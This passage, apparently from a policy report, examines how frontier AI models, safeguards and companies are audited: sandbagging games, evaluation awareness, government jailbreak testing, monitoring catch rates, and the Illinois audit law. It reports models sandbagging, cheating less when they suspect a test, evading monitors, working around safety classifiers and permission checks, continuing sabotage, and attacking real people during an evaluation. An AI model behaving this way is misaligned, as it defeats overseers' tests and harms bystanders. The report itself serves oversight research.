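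The tests may also be too easy to show what a model cannot do. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not set a limit. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on trends from earlier models, a small amount of information from Anthropic, and weaknesses it had seen in Mythos 5, such as poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

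METR relied on the company again when it evaluated Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) concluded that this model was a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. It based this conclusion partly on one test and partly on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. It also referred readers to a separate assessment for which it had seen much more of the company's internal information. Answering even a model-level question, such as what a model can do, may therefore require evidence from the people who use it every day.

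Testers face a further problem if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran the game with FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which showed that they still had the ability. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to say which models were sandbagging.

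The team spent 160 person-hours reading answers, trying prompts and using probes, which are simple detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three that were not sandbagging. The probes did better than the black-box methods, but the distracting habits also triggered them. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly, which was still worse than guessing.

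After training on a single correct answer to a question from the test, both sandbagging models performed at their full ability. Some of the models that were not sandbagging also improved, so the auditors could not treat improvement as proof of sandbagging. An auditor assessing whether a model could help build a weapon does not need that proof, only a measure of how well the model performs once any underperformance, deliberate or not, has been removed. Judging whether the model can be trusted does require distinguishing deliberate underperformance from other kinds, and the experiment offers no reliable way to do that.

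Permission to train the model may therefore matter more for a capability audit than permission to look inside it. The company could run the training on its own machines, so the auditor would not need a copy of the weights. But Taylor and colleagues used tests with clear right answers, and training on examples from other tests did not work. Suitable examples may not exist for a long research project or for a weapons task that nobody should demonstrate. Their password-controlled models may also be easier to correct than a model that reasons about when to hold back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases part of its argument on what the company's models cannot do, and it lists the possibility of stronger hidden capabilities among its limitations.

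### When the model recognises the test

Attempts to observe a model's behaviour can fail if the model treats the situation as a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The institute's figures from a year earlier were much lower. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5 per cent of cases without written reasoning and 36.3 per cent with it, compared with 12.7 and 17.1 per cent for an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. The institute kept changing its scenarios, so these figures do not form a clean trend, but a rate of 96 per cent leaves hardly any runs in which the model did not suspect a test to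 compare with the others.

Some evidence suggests that the latest models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs on a task that tempted it to do so, but in 7 per cent after a line was added saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had almost no effect on Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. These results come from a couple of days' work on a single artificial task, and peralice calls the work tentative. If the effect holds more widely, a test that the model recognises could understate its cheating about fivefold.

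Anthropic's own figures also suggest that models often suspect they are being tested, but they measure something narrower. An AI investigator examined the internal activity behind each conversation in the company's audit, and a judge scored whether the model both treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 met this threshold in 43 per cent of conversations, Opus 5.5 in 36 per cent and Opus 5 in 32 per cent. These figures are lower than the institute's 96 per cent partly because they count only cases where the suspicion made a difference. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of what the difference was, so a reader cannot tell whether the model became more careful, more careless or just more talkative about tests, and cannot correct the audit's results.

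### More realistic tests and a look inside

One response is to make tests look more like ordinary work. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and working environment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and added tasks based on the institute's use of it. They then showed models pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which came from a test. The best model was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and most models did worse than guessing.

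The disguise failed when the researchers added the situations they wanted to study, in which a model has a chance to sabotage safety research, and models could again tell the test from real use. The task rather than the environment gave the test away, and better simulation can do little about that because few models are yet given such high-stakes work. Souly and colleagues argue that this need not spoil a test if the same task would arouse the same suspicion in real use. Their argument is fair for tasks that occur in real use, but it does little to address the rare situation in which a model is sure that nobody is watching.

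UK AISI's later *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* tested four newer models in 297 scenarios and found no spontaneous sabotage, although all four could reliably recognise the scenarios when asked. In a second test, some models started partway through a task in which earlier steps already showed an attempt at sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent and Opus 4.7 in none. This is indirect evidence of risk, because a real model may seldom inherit such a task, but an auditor who ran only the ordinary scenarios would have missed the difference between these models.

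The other response is to look for the suspicion inside the model, as Anthropic did. This can catch a model that has recognised a test without mentioning it. Researchers can also change the model's internal activity so that it acts as if it were in real use, which Hua and colleagues tried in 2025. If its behaviour gets worse, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. But the change could itself cause bad behaviour and make a well-behaved model look dangerous, much as honesty steering in AuditBench made models confess to faults they did not have. An outside auditor would need white-box access to attempt any of this, and considerable practice to interpret the result.

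Recognising a test does not excuse a model's bad behaviour in it. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing in the situation is real.

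A failed test can thus count against a model whether or not the model recognised it as a test, but passing is weaker evidence of good behaviour the more often models recognise tests. The problem seems to be growing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. To learn how a model behaves outside staged situations, an auditor needs records of real use, which come from the monitoring systems around the model.

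## System-level audits: security certificates and government safeguard tests

Monitoring is part of the system level, which outsiders already examine in two ways. Accounting and certification firms check a company's information security against a published standard, and government specialists test its safeguards by trying to defeat them.

### What a security certificate covers

The best-known forms of security assurance are SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. Business customers often ask a software supplier for one or both before trusting it with their data.

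In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm assesses a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every examination covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The company also writes the description of the system under examination, so it decides what counts as part of that system.

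A Type I report covers only the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type II report also covers how they operated over a period, usually between three months and a year. For example, to test a rule that employees lose access to the weights on the day they leave, a Type II auditor would sample people who left during the period and compare each person's last day with the date their access ended. The Type II report lists any tests that failed. The auditor can still give a clean opinion if the failures are minor, so a customer would have to read the report to learn about them.

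ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation identifies risks to its information, chooses controls and checks that they work. A certification body audits this process and issues a certificate, normally valid for three years, with a smaller audit each year. Here too the organisation defines the scope. It must also write a statement of applicability, listing which of the standard's 93 reference controls it uses and giving its reasons for leaving out the rest.

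Neither scheme was designed specifically for dangerous AI capabilities. An auditor could confirm that only authorised engineers can change a classifier without finding out whether it recognises a request for help with a weapon. Work has begun on more relevant criteria. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into practical assessments.

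### Whether the boundary includes the weights

SOC 2 exists to reassure customers, so an AI developer could reasonably limit the examination to its chatbot and API. The servers behind those products hold a copy of the weights, and even a narrow examination may cover some of that copy's protections. But the company keeps other copies on its training clusters and research systems, and a thief needs only the least protected one. Concluding from a product certificate that the weights are safe would be what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, which means drawing a wrong conclusion about the whole from a sound finding about one part.

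A company's security certificate therefore covers its training clusters, stored copies of unfinished models and staff tools for using unreleased models only if the system description or scope statement names them. Anything not named there should count as unexamined.

A Type II report also tests only the controls in place during the period it covers. OpenAI tightened its internal security after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encryption and stricter access controls for copies of that model, and monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a task. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet the new rules until it complied. A Type II report for a period ending in June 2026 would contain no tests of these measures, however wide its boundary.

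The same document lists the company's defences against theft of the weights, including limits on outgoing traffic, monitoring for attempts to copy weights out, and a programme on insider risk, but it gives no results from an outside test of them. Some would be easy to test. If the weights fill one terabyte and the company caps outgoing traffic at one gigabyte an hour, a thief needs 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to copy them over the network. An auditor could try to exceed the cap with a harmless file of the same size and see how long it takes someone to notice. The auditor would also need to look for routes the cap does not cover, such as a backup or an employee with physical access to the machines.

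### What government testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, and the UK's AISI both test OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards under voluntary agreements. The companies described this work in September 2025, in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

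The testers had much more access than customers do. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the hidden reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also turned off account bans so that testing could continue after an attack raised an alarm. Anthropic supplied versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses. Those testing Anthropic's models could see the classifiers' scores during testing, so they could tell whether an attempt had come close to getting past them.

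| Testers | Target | Reported weaknesses | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | ChatGPT Agent, which acts on websites for a user | Two new security flaws; an attack using them worked about half the time | OpenAI fixed them within one business day |
| UK AISI | Biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | More than a dozen detailed reports, some on settings that let content avoid checks | OpenAI changed product settings, enforcement and classifier training |
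| CAISI and UK AISI | Anthropic's classifiers, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Several kinds, including methods that worked across many forbidden requests | Anthropic patched some and redesigned its safeguards in response to one |

CAISI at first thought the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then found that combining them with a different kind of attack could have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. An auditor who rated each flaw separately would probably have given both a low priority.

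A patch stops the attack that the testers reported, while a redesign may stop a whole family of attacks. An auditor following up a finding should therefore try variations of the attack as well as the original.

The public evidence comes mostly from the companies tested, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both AISI and NIST, the parent agency of CAISI, referred readers to the companies' posts for details. AISI also said that its biosecurity work with the two companies revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. OpenAI gave an approximate number of reports, Anthropic gave only examples, and neither said how many weaknesses remained open. This evidence shows that the tests find real faults and that the companies act on at least some of them, but it isn't enough to calculate a failure rate or compare the companies fairly.

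### How much effort it takes to break a safeguard

Every system that AISI had tested by December 2025 was vulnerable to some form of bypass, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. All of them would fail a test of whether a bypass exists, so testers also measure how much effort a bypass takes. The time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general method that works on many forbidden requests) rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase.

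Results from 2026 show that protection is still uneven. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that AISI's testers needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. In July, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared four leading models by the cost of reliably jailbreaking them. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but it jailbroke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Costs across the four models differed more than a hundredfold.

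The newest models have held up better still against private testers. Four firms attacked GPT-6 Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that one contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working attack from the model alone. In four sessions, however, its testers got one by combining Fable 5.1's answers to permitted requests with the work of a weaker model. Anthropic considers the weaker model's contribution critical, and may be right. But the safeguards worked as intended in each exchange, so testing one company's product in isolation could easily miss this kind of misuse.

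The public can also spend far more time on attacks than the testers' seventy-four hours. A thousand people who each spend three hours trying to get past the safeguards put in about forty times as much. They lack the testers' skills and inside knowledge, and the company may ban them before they succeed. OpenAI reported that by the end of AISI's work in 2025, an attacker would have triggered many alarms while developing a successful method. But members of the public can keep trying after the testers' contract ends.

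### Access that can lapse

Because the agreements are voluntary, a government may not get to test a model at all. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported in September that the company had bypassed the institute (AISI) for the first time. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their next models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited a US official who said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

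AISI regained access, and by December it had tested newer models from both companies. But its latest published test of OpenAI's models, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), measured whether the models could break into a simulated company network with their cyber safeguards turned off. AISI warns that the results do not reflect performance in public use. The test is a model-level test of the capabilities that the safeguards have to contain, but someone who reads only that AISI has tested GPT-6.2 Astra could mistake it for a test of the safeguards.

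In July 2026, AISI also published early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally. A security certificate for a public product would not cover those monitors, and neither would an ordinary test of the product's jailbreak defences.

### Why a checklist and an attack give different answers

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between confirming a developer's own work and testing its safety claims by other methods, including attacks. An auditor with a checklist does the first. This works well for checking whether a control exists, covers everything it should and has an owner, and the auditor can go through hundreds of controls. Attackers examine far fewer, but they can find a weakness that nobody thought to put on the list. If they fail, the safeguards may be strong or the attack may have been poor.

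Auditing a monitoring system takes more than a checklist or an attack on the detector alone. Suppose the system logs every exchange and raises an alert on 90 per cent of the harmful ones, but the company has only enough staff to read a third of the alerts. A checklist auditor could correctly record that logging is complete, that alerts work and that trained staff review them. An attacker who tested only the detector would report that it flags 90 per cent of harmful exchanges. If staff pick alerts at random and recognise every harmful exchange they read, the company catches 30 per cent of harmful exchanges (0.9 × 1/3).

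Improving the detector to 99 per cent would raise the share of harmful exchanges that staff find to only 33 per cent, while doubling the number of readers would raise it to 60 per cent. A more sensitive detector could even lower that share by raising more false alarms. If a detector flags 900 of 1,000 harmful exchanges and raises 2,100 false alarms, staff who can read 1,000 of these 3,000 alerts will find about 300 harmful exchanges. If engineers make the detector more sensitive, so that it flags 950 harmful exchanges but raises 4,050 false alarms, the same staff can read only a fifth of the alerts and will find about 190.

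OpenAI's monitor for misaligned behaviour can automatically pause a conversation when it detects something severe. Because the monitor runs while the agent works, harm can happen before it pauses the conversation. For some requests through one of OpenAI's APIs, it can send an alert but cannot connect the requests into one history or pause them. To measure the whole process, including delays, an auditor would have to plant realistic test cases in each product and follow them from the first log entry until a person or program stops the activity. Neither a list of controls nor a test of the detector can measure this.

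### What the safeguards have to catch

How much harm gets past a monitor also depends on the model, and two models from the same company can differ widely. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, Sol would let through 4,100 of 10,000 attempts and Astra 850. If the same monitoring system caught 30 per cent of the attempts each model let through, it would miss 2,870 with Sol and 595 with Astra. The real difference is probably smaller, because OpenAI's attacking programs had learned to beat earlier models.

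The risk also depends on how much damage each failure could do. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical level for cyber capability, so one of its 595 missed exchanges could do more damage than one of Sol's. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI found that, with the cyber classifiers off, Astra attempted attacks nobody had asked for more often than the two earlier OpenAI models in the comparison. A test with the classifiers on would have shown how many of these attempts they stopped, but could have hidden that Astra was making more of them.

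In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass mattered little, since many weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless coding work. It says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong, but this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view. Judging how serious the original bypass was required model-level evidence of how much it added to what an attacker could already do, which testing the safeguards alone could not provide.

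### Whether strong safeguards make the model matter less

One argument for spending most of an audit budget on the system layer is that safeguards exist because nobody fully understands the models. If safeguards reliably block every dangerous request, the company does not need to know exactly what would have happened without them.

Anthropic's products give this argument some support. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 to the public with strong safeguards and restricts Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. When Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a cyber request, most Anthropic products send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers fired consistently across Anthropic's tests of cyber capability, so the company concluded that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with such tasks than Opus 4.8. The difference in risk between the two products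 therefore comes entirely from the system layer and the choice of customers.

The argument holds only if the controls work against the model they contain. Some of OpenAI's classifiers read a model's internal activity. The patterns in that activity differ from model to model, so OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model, and a good result for last year's classifier is weak evidence about this year's.

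The model itself can also defeat a control. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read. When told to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI has mostly seen this when it told the model to evade oversight, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks security rules less often than the previous model. But if a company relies on monitors because it does not understand a model's aims, it cannot assume that the model will never try to evade those monitors.

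Anthropic's internal monitoring detected Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, apparently to finish a user's task. These cases and a related kind made up less than 0.01 per cent of monitored exchanges, which could still mean almost 1,000 in 10 million. The figure excludes any cases that the monitoring missed.

A system-level auditor can therefore leave many questions about the model unanswered, including why it behaves as it does, but has to know how well the model can defeat the safeguards. The auditor also has to check the security of the weights, since the other safeguards have no effect on a stolen copy.

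OpenAI's full report on Astra's safeguards went to its Safety Advisory Group, which made a recommendation, and the company's leaders then decided that the protection was sufficient. Judging that decision takes governance-level evidence, such as whether the leaders saw the testers' findings and how much remaining risk they accepted. Testers can say how long they attacked a system and what they found, but good results on all of these audits would not establish that the company was right to release the model.

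## Compliance audits: the Illinois law and the White House accord

A compliance audit can establish whether a company's leaders followed the rules, though the auditor may not be able to tell whether they were right to release a model. Illinois will require annual compliance audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. In both cases, each company writes most of the rules it will be audited against.

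### Who has to hire an auditor

The legal duty comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, often called SB 315. The state Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

The Act requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates.

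Training compute is an imperfect guide to danger. Illinois does not require an audit of a company whose best model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, even if that model outperforms a rival's that took twice as many. If a company has one model above the Act's compute threshold and several below it, the safety framework it must publish need only cover the one above, so an audit limited to the Act's requirements would not examine the others.

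The Act also limits which harms count. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. This definition does not cover discrimination or leaks of personal data, which concerned Mökander and colleagues.

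The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. A company that grows large enough after that has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company that hires its first auditor late in 2028 might not publish a report until 2029.

### What the auditor has to decide

The auditor's report has two main parts. One states whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the Act and describes any material deviations. The other assesses the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior people in charge of compliance and given them enough power.

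Under Section 10, a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state a summary of any assessments of risks from internal deployment, normally every three months. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

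The Act's audit requirement refers to "this Section", and the duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), describes the audit more broadly, as covering all the developer's obligations under the Act. On the narrower reading, a company could take two months to tell the state that it had lost control of a model and someone had been hurt, and still pass its audit, because the auditor would check only whether staff had followed the company's own incident-response procedure.

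The legislators may have intended a wider audit. Another section lets developers comply with a federal regime instead, provided that regime requires audits of incident reporting "substantially equivalent" to those in the Act. That condition would be odd if the Illinois audit left out incident reporting. A developer can avoid this uncertainty by asking its auditor to cover the whole Act. The extra work would be small, because serious incidents should be rare and whistleblower notices are easy to check.

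The Act does not define "substantially complied". Keeping 39 of the 40 promises in a framework sounds like substantial compliance if the company's one failure was updating a web page late, but not if it skipped the weapons tests on its most capable model. Readers should therefore look at the list of material deviations before the overall verdict.

### How far the audit reaches into models and safeguards

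The Illinois General Assembly listed ten subjects that a framework must address. The seven below matter most for the scope of an audit.

| What the framework must describe | Layer | What a compliance auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| How the company decides whether a model is dangerous | Model | Whether it carried out the assessments it described |
| Which safeguards it applies as a result | System | Whether those safeguards were in place |
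| How it protects unreleased weights | System | Whether staff followed the stated security practices |
| How it identifies and responds to serious incidents | System | Whether staff followed the stated procedure |
| How it reviews tests and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Governance | Whether the review took place before the decision |
| How it makes sure that staff carry out the framework | Governance | Whether the people responsible had authority and used it |
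| How it manages risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight | All three | Whether it assessed and managed those risks as described |

The audit covers governance directly, since the auditor has to assess internal controls and the power of the people who run them, whatever the company's framework contains. It covers the model and its safeguards only where the company makes commitments about them in the framework. If the company states that a classifier blocks 99 per cent of requests for help with weapons, the auditor has to find evidence for that figure and may need to test the classifier. If the company promises only "appropriate safeguards", the auditor can do little more than confirm that some exist.

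The term "unreleased" weights in the table is ambiguous in a way that affects security audits. It could mean the weights of models the company has not yet launched, or all weights it has not published. The second reading makes more sense, because a thief could do as much harm with the weights of a model already on sale. But the Act does not settle which reading applies, and a company could use the first to keep its best-known models out of the security review.

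The auditor's right of access is also limited. The developer must hand over all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but the Act does not mention interviews or testing a model. An auditor who needs either would have to argue that it counts as "materials" or get it into the contract. The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but an auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to show later what evidence supported a conclusion.

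### How a reviewer checks a promise

The most detailed treatment of compliance reviews for safety frameworks, a 2025 paper by Homewood and colleagues, divides review design into six questions: who conducts the review, what information they use, how they assess compliance, what the company discloses, how the findings affect development and release, and when reviews take place. For each question, the paper suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach.

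The Illinois Act requires an independent outsider to conduct a review once a year and the company to publish a redacted report, rather than just a statement that the review took place. It leaves the method to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although, as Krywko reported, nobody has yet agreed on such standards for AI safety. The Act also doesn't specify limited or reasonable assurance, so either a light review or a deep one could satisfy it.

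The reviewer would have to turn each promise into statements that are either true or false. Suppose a framework promises that the company will test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons before release, and repeat the tests if further training makes the model substantially more capable. The reviewer would first find out which version of the framework was in force on each release date. They would then check whether the company ran the tests, whether it ran them before release, which version of the model it tested, and whether it should have repeated the tests.

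If the company tested a model in March, trained it for another six weeks and released it in May, dated test reports and training logs would establish those facts. Judging whether the model changed "substantially" is harder. The Act requires the framework to explain how the company decides that a model has changed enough to require new disclosures, so the reviewer can first check whether the company applied the same rule here. If engineers compared the model's performance before and after the extra training and recorded why they saw no need for new tests, the reviewer can judge their reasoning. Without that comparison, the reviewer cannot conclude that the company kept its promise, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

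The number of cases to check varies greatly between promises. A developer that makes a major release every 110 days has three or four a year, so a reviewer can examine them all. A promise that only authorised staff can access the model weights may cover many thousands of log entries, so the reviewer has to sample them. Release decisions, which matter most, are therefore among the easiest to check completely, provided the company kept records of them.

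With an annual review, however, customers may have been using a model for most of a year before the auditor finds that the company skipped a test. Homewood and colleagues ask how findings should guide development and release, but the Act has almost no provisions on this. A deviation does not stop a launch or force the company to withdraw a model. A company that wanted earlier warning could have its internal audit team run the same checks just before each release and leave the outside auditor to examine that team's work.

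### Following a weak framework perfectly

One objection to the Illinois Act is that a company can comply perfectly with a weak framework. The Act requires only that the framework describe how the company "approaches" each subject. It lets the company set its own danger thresholds and sets no minimum standard for the tests or the safeguards.

A compliance audit can be misleading as well as uninformative, because it checks each company against its own promises. Company A might promise to have two outside groups test each model with its safeguards removed, and to hold back the release if either group finds that the model gives serious help with a weapon. Company B might promise to consider the results of appropriate testing. If each then hired one outside group, got a reassuring result and released its model, only company A would have broken its framework. Anyone who compared the two audit reports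 would think company B was safer, although both companies behaved identically.

The Act also makes it risky to promise too much, since a developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty. Suppose each promise has a 2 per cent chance of being broken each year, independently of the others. A company with 10 promises has an 18 per cent chance of breaking at least one, and a company with 40 has a 55 per cent chance. Its lawyers would have good reason to cut promises or make them vaguer. Brundage and colleagues found that companies' claims about their safeguards were already too vague to verify.

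Some provisions discourage vague or weak commitments. The framework is public, so critics can see when it is vague. A company that materially weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that implies its safeguards are strong when its own tests show otherwise may break the ban on misleading statements, although a statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt. The auditor also assesses internal controls, so it can report that a company kept its promises but lacked the controls to do so reliably.

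The auditor has less room to criticise the promises themselves. The report must include recommendations when there are material deviations, but these concern the company's processes for complying. An auditor is free to add that a danger threshold is far too high, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor is unlikely to ask for this. Covering the point properly would require what Homewood and colleagues call an adequacy review.

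The objection is right about what a clean verdict means, but compliance audits can still be useful. Many frameworks already contain some specific commitments, and until now outsiders have mostly had to trust companies to keep them. Finding a skipped test is valuable even if the rest of the framework is weak. It makes sense to read a compliance report alongside the framework and give credit only for promises that would have been hard to keep.

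### Who may audit, who reads the report, and what a breach costs

An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. Neither the auditor nor the audited company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must name the people involved, describe the method and the information they reviewed, and disclose any conflicts of interest.

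The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and may apply the same redactions if they ask for the report. The full findings may therefore stay with the developer and the auditor it chose.

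Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These are about 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the Act covers, with revenue just over $500 million, and are trivial for the largest developers. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the Act. A published finding that a company broke its own safety rules could do more damage than the fine, because customers, insurers and people suing the company would read it.

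### California, the EU and a federal substitute

Illinois based much of its law on earlier ones in California and New York, which have the same computing threshold, but added an audit requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from developers' own documentation to independent verification. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and describe how it uses outside assessors, but doesn't require anyone independent to confirm that the description is true.

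Two other California bills, as introduced in 2025, took different approaches to auditing. SB 813 proposed letting state-approved private bodies set safety standards and certify developers that met them, which would give those developers some protection in lawsuits. The scope of an audit would have depended on the private body's standards, which might or might not have been stricter than the developer's own. AB 1405 proposed that auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct. It dealt more with who may audit than with what auditors must examine.

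The EU's Code of Practice covers more of the model than the Illinois law. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, with exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. The code's eighth commitment, on assurance to the board, also sets a harder test than the Illinois law because it concerns whether risk management is adequate. But much of that assurance can come from inside the company, and the public may never see it, whereas the Illinois law requires an outside auditor and a published report.

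The Illinois law lets developers comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document if the state agency finds the federal requirements for audits and incident reporting at least equivalent. No such federal law looked close in the autumn of 2026. Duball reported on 30 September, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that Congress was at an impasse and that President Trump still opposed federal legislation. Trump had just agreed the "morally binding" commitments with the companies.

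### What the White House accord puts in scope

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the commitment morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

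The companies agreed to four "layers" of controls and audits, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail. "Layers" here refers to who does the checking, rather than to the model, system and governance layers. First, each company runs controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

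Under the White House accord, the outside auditor has to establish whether "controls, monitoring, and detection" are operating as intended. This test of operating effectiveness is in one respect more demanding than the Illinois audit, in which an auditor might accept that a company has the monitor it promised without checking whether it works. Most of the accord audit would be at the system level, but it would extend to the model wherever a control consists of a test, such as a check for dangerous capabilities during training.

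But the company again decides what "as intended" means. In the earlier example, staff had time to read only a third of the monitoring system's alerts and so caught 30 per cent of harmful exchanges. If the company had planned for that many staff, the system would be operating as intended. An auditor could avoid this result by asking the company to state the intended catch rate in advance, and by reporting the rate as well as the verdict.

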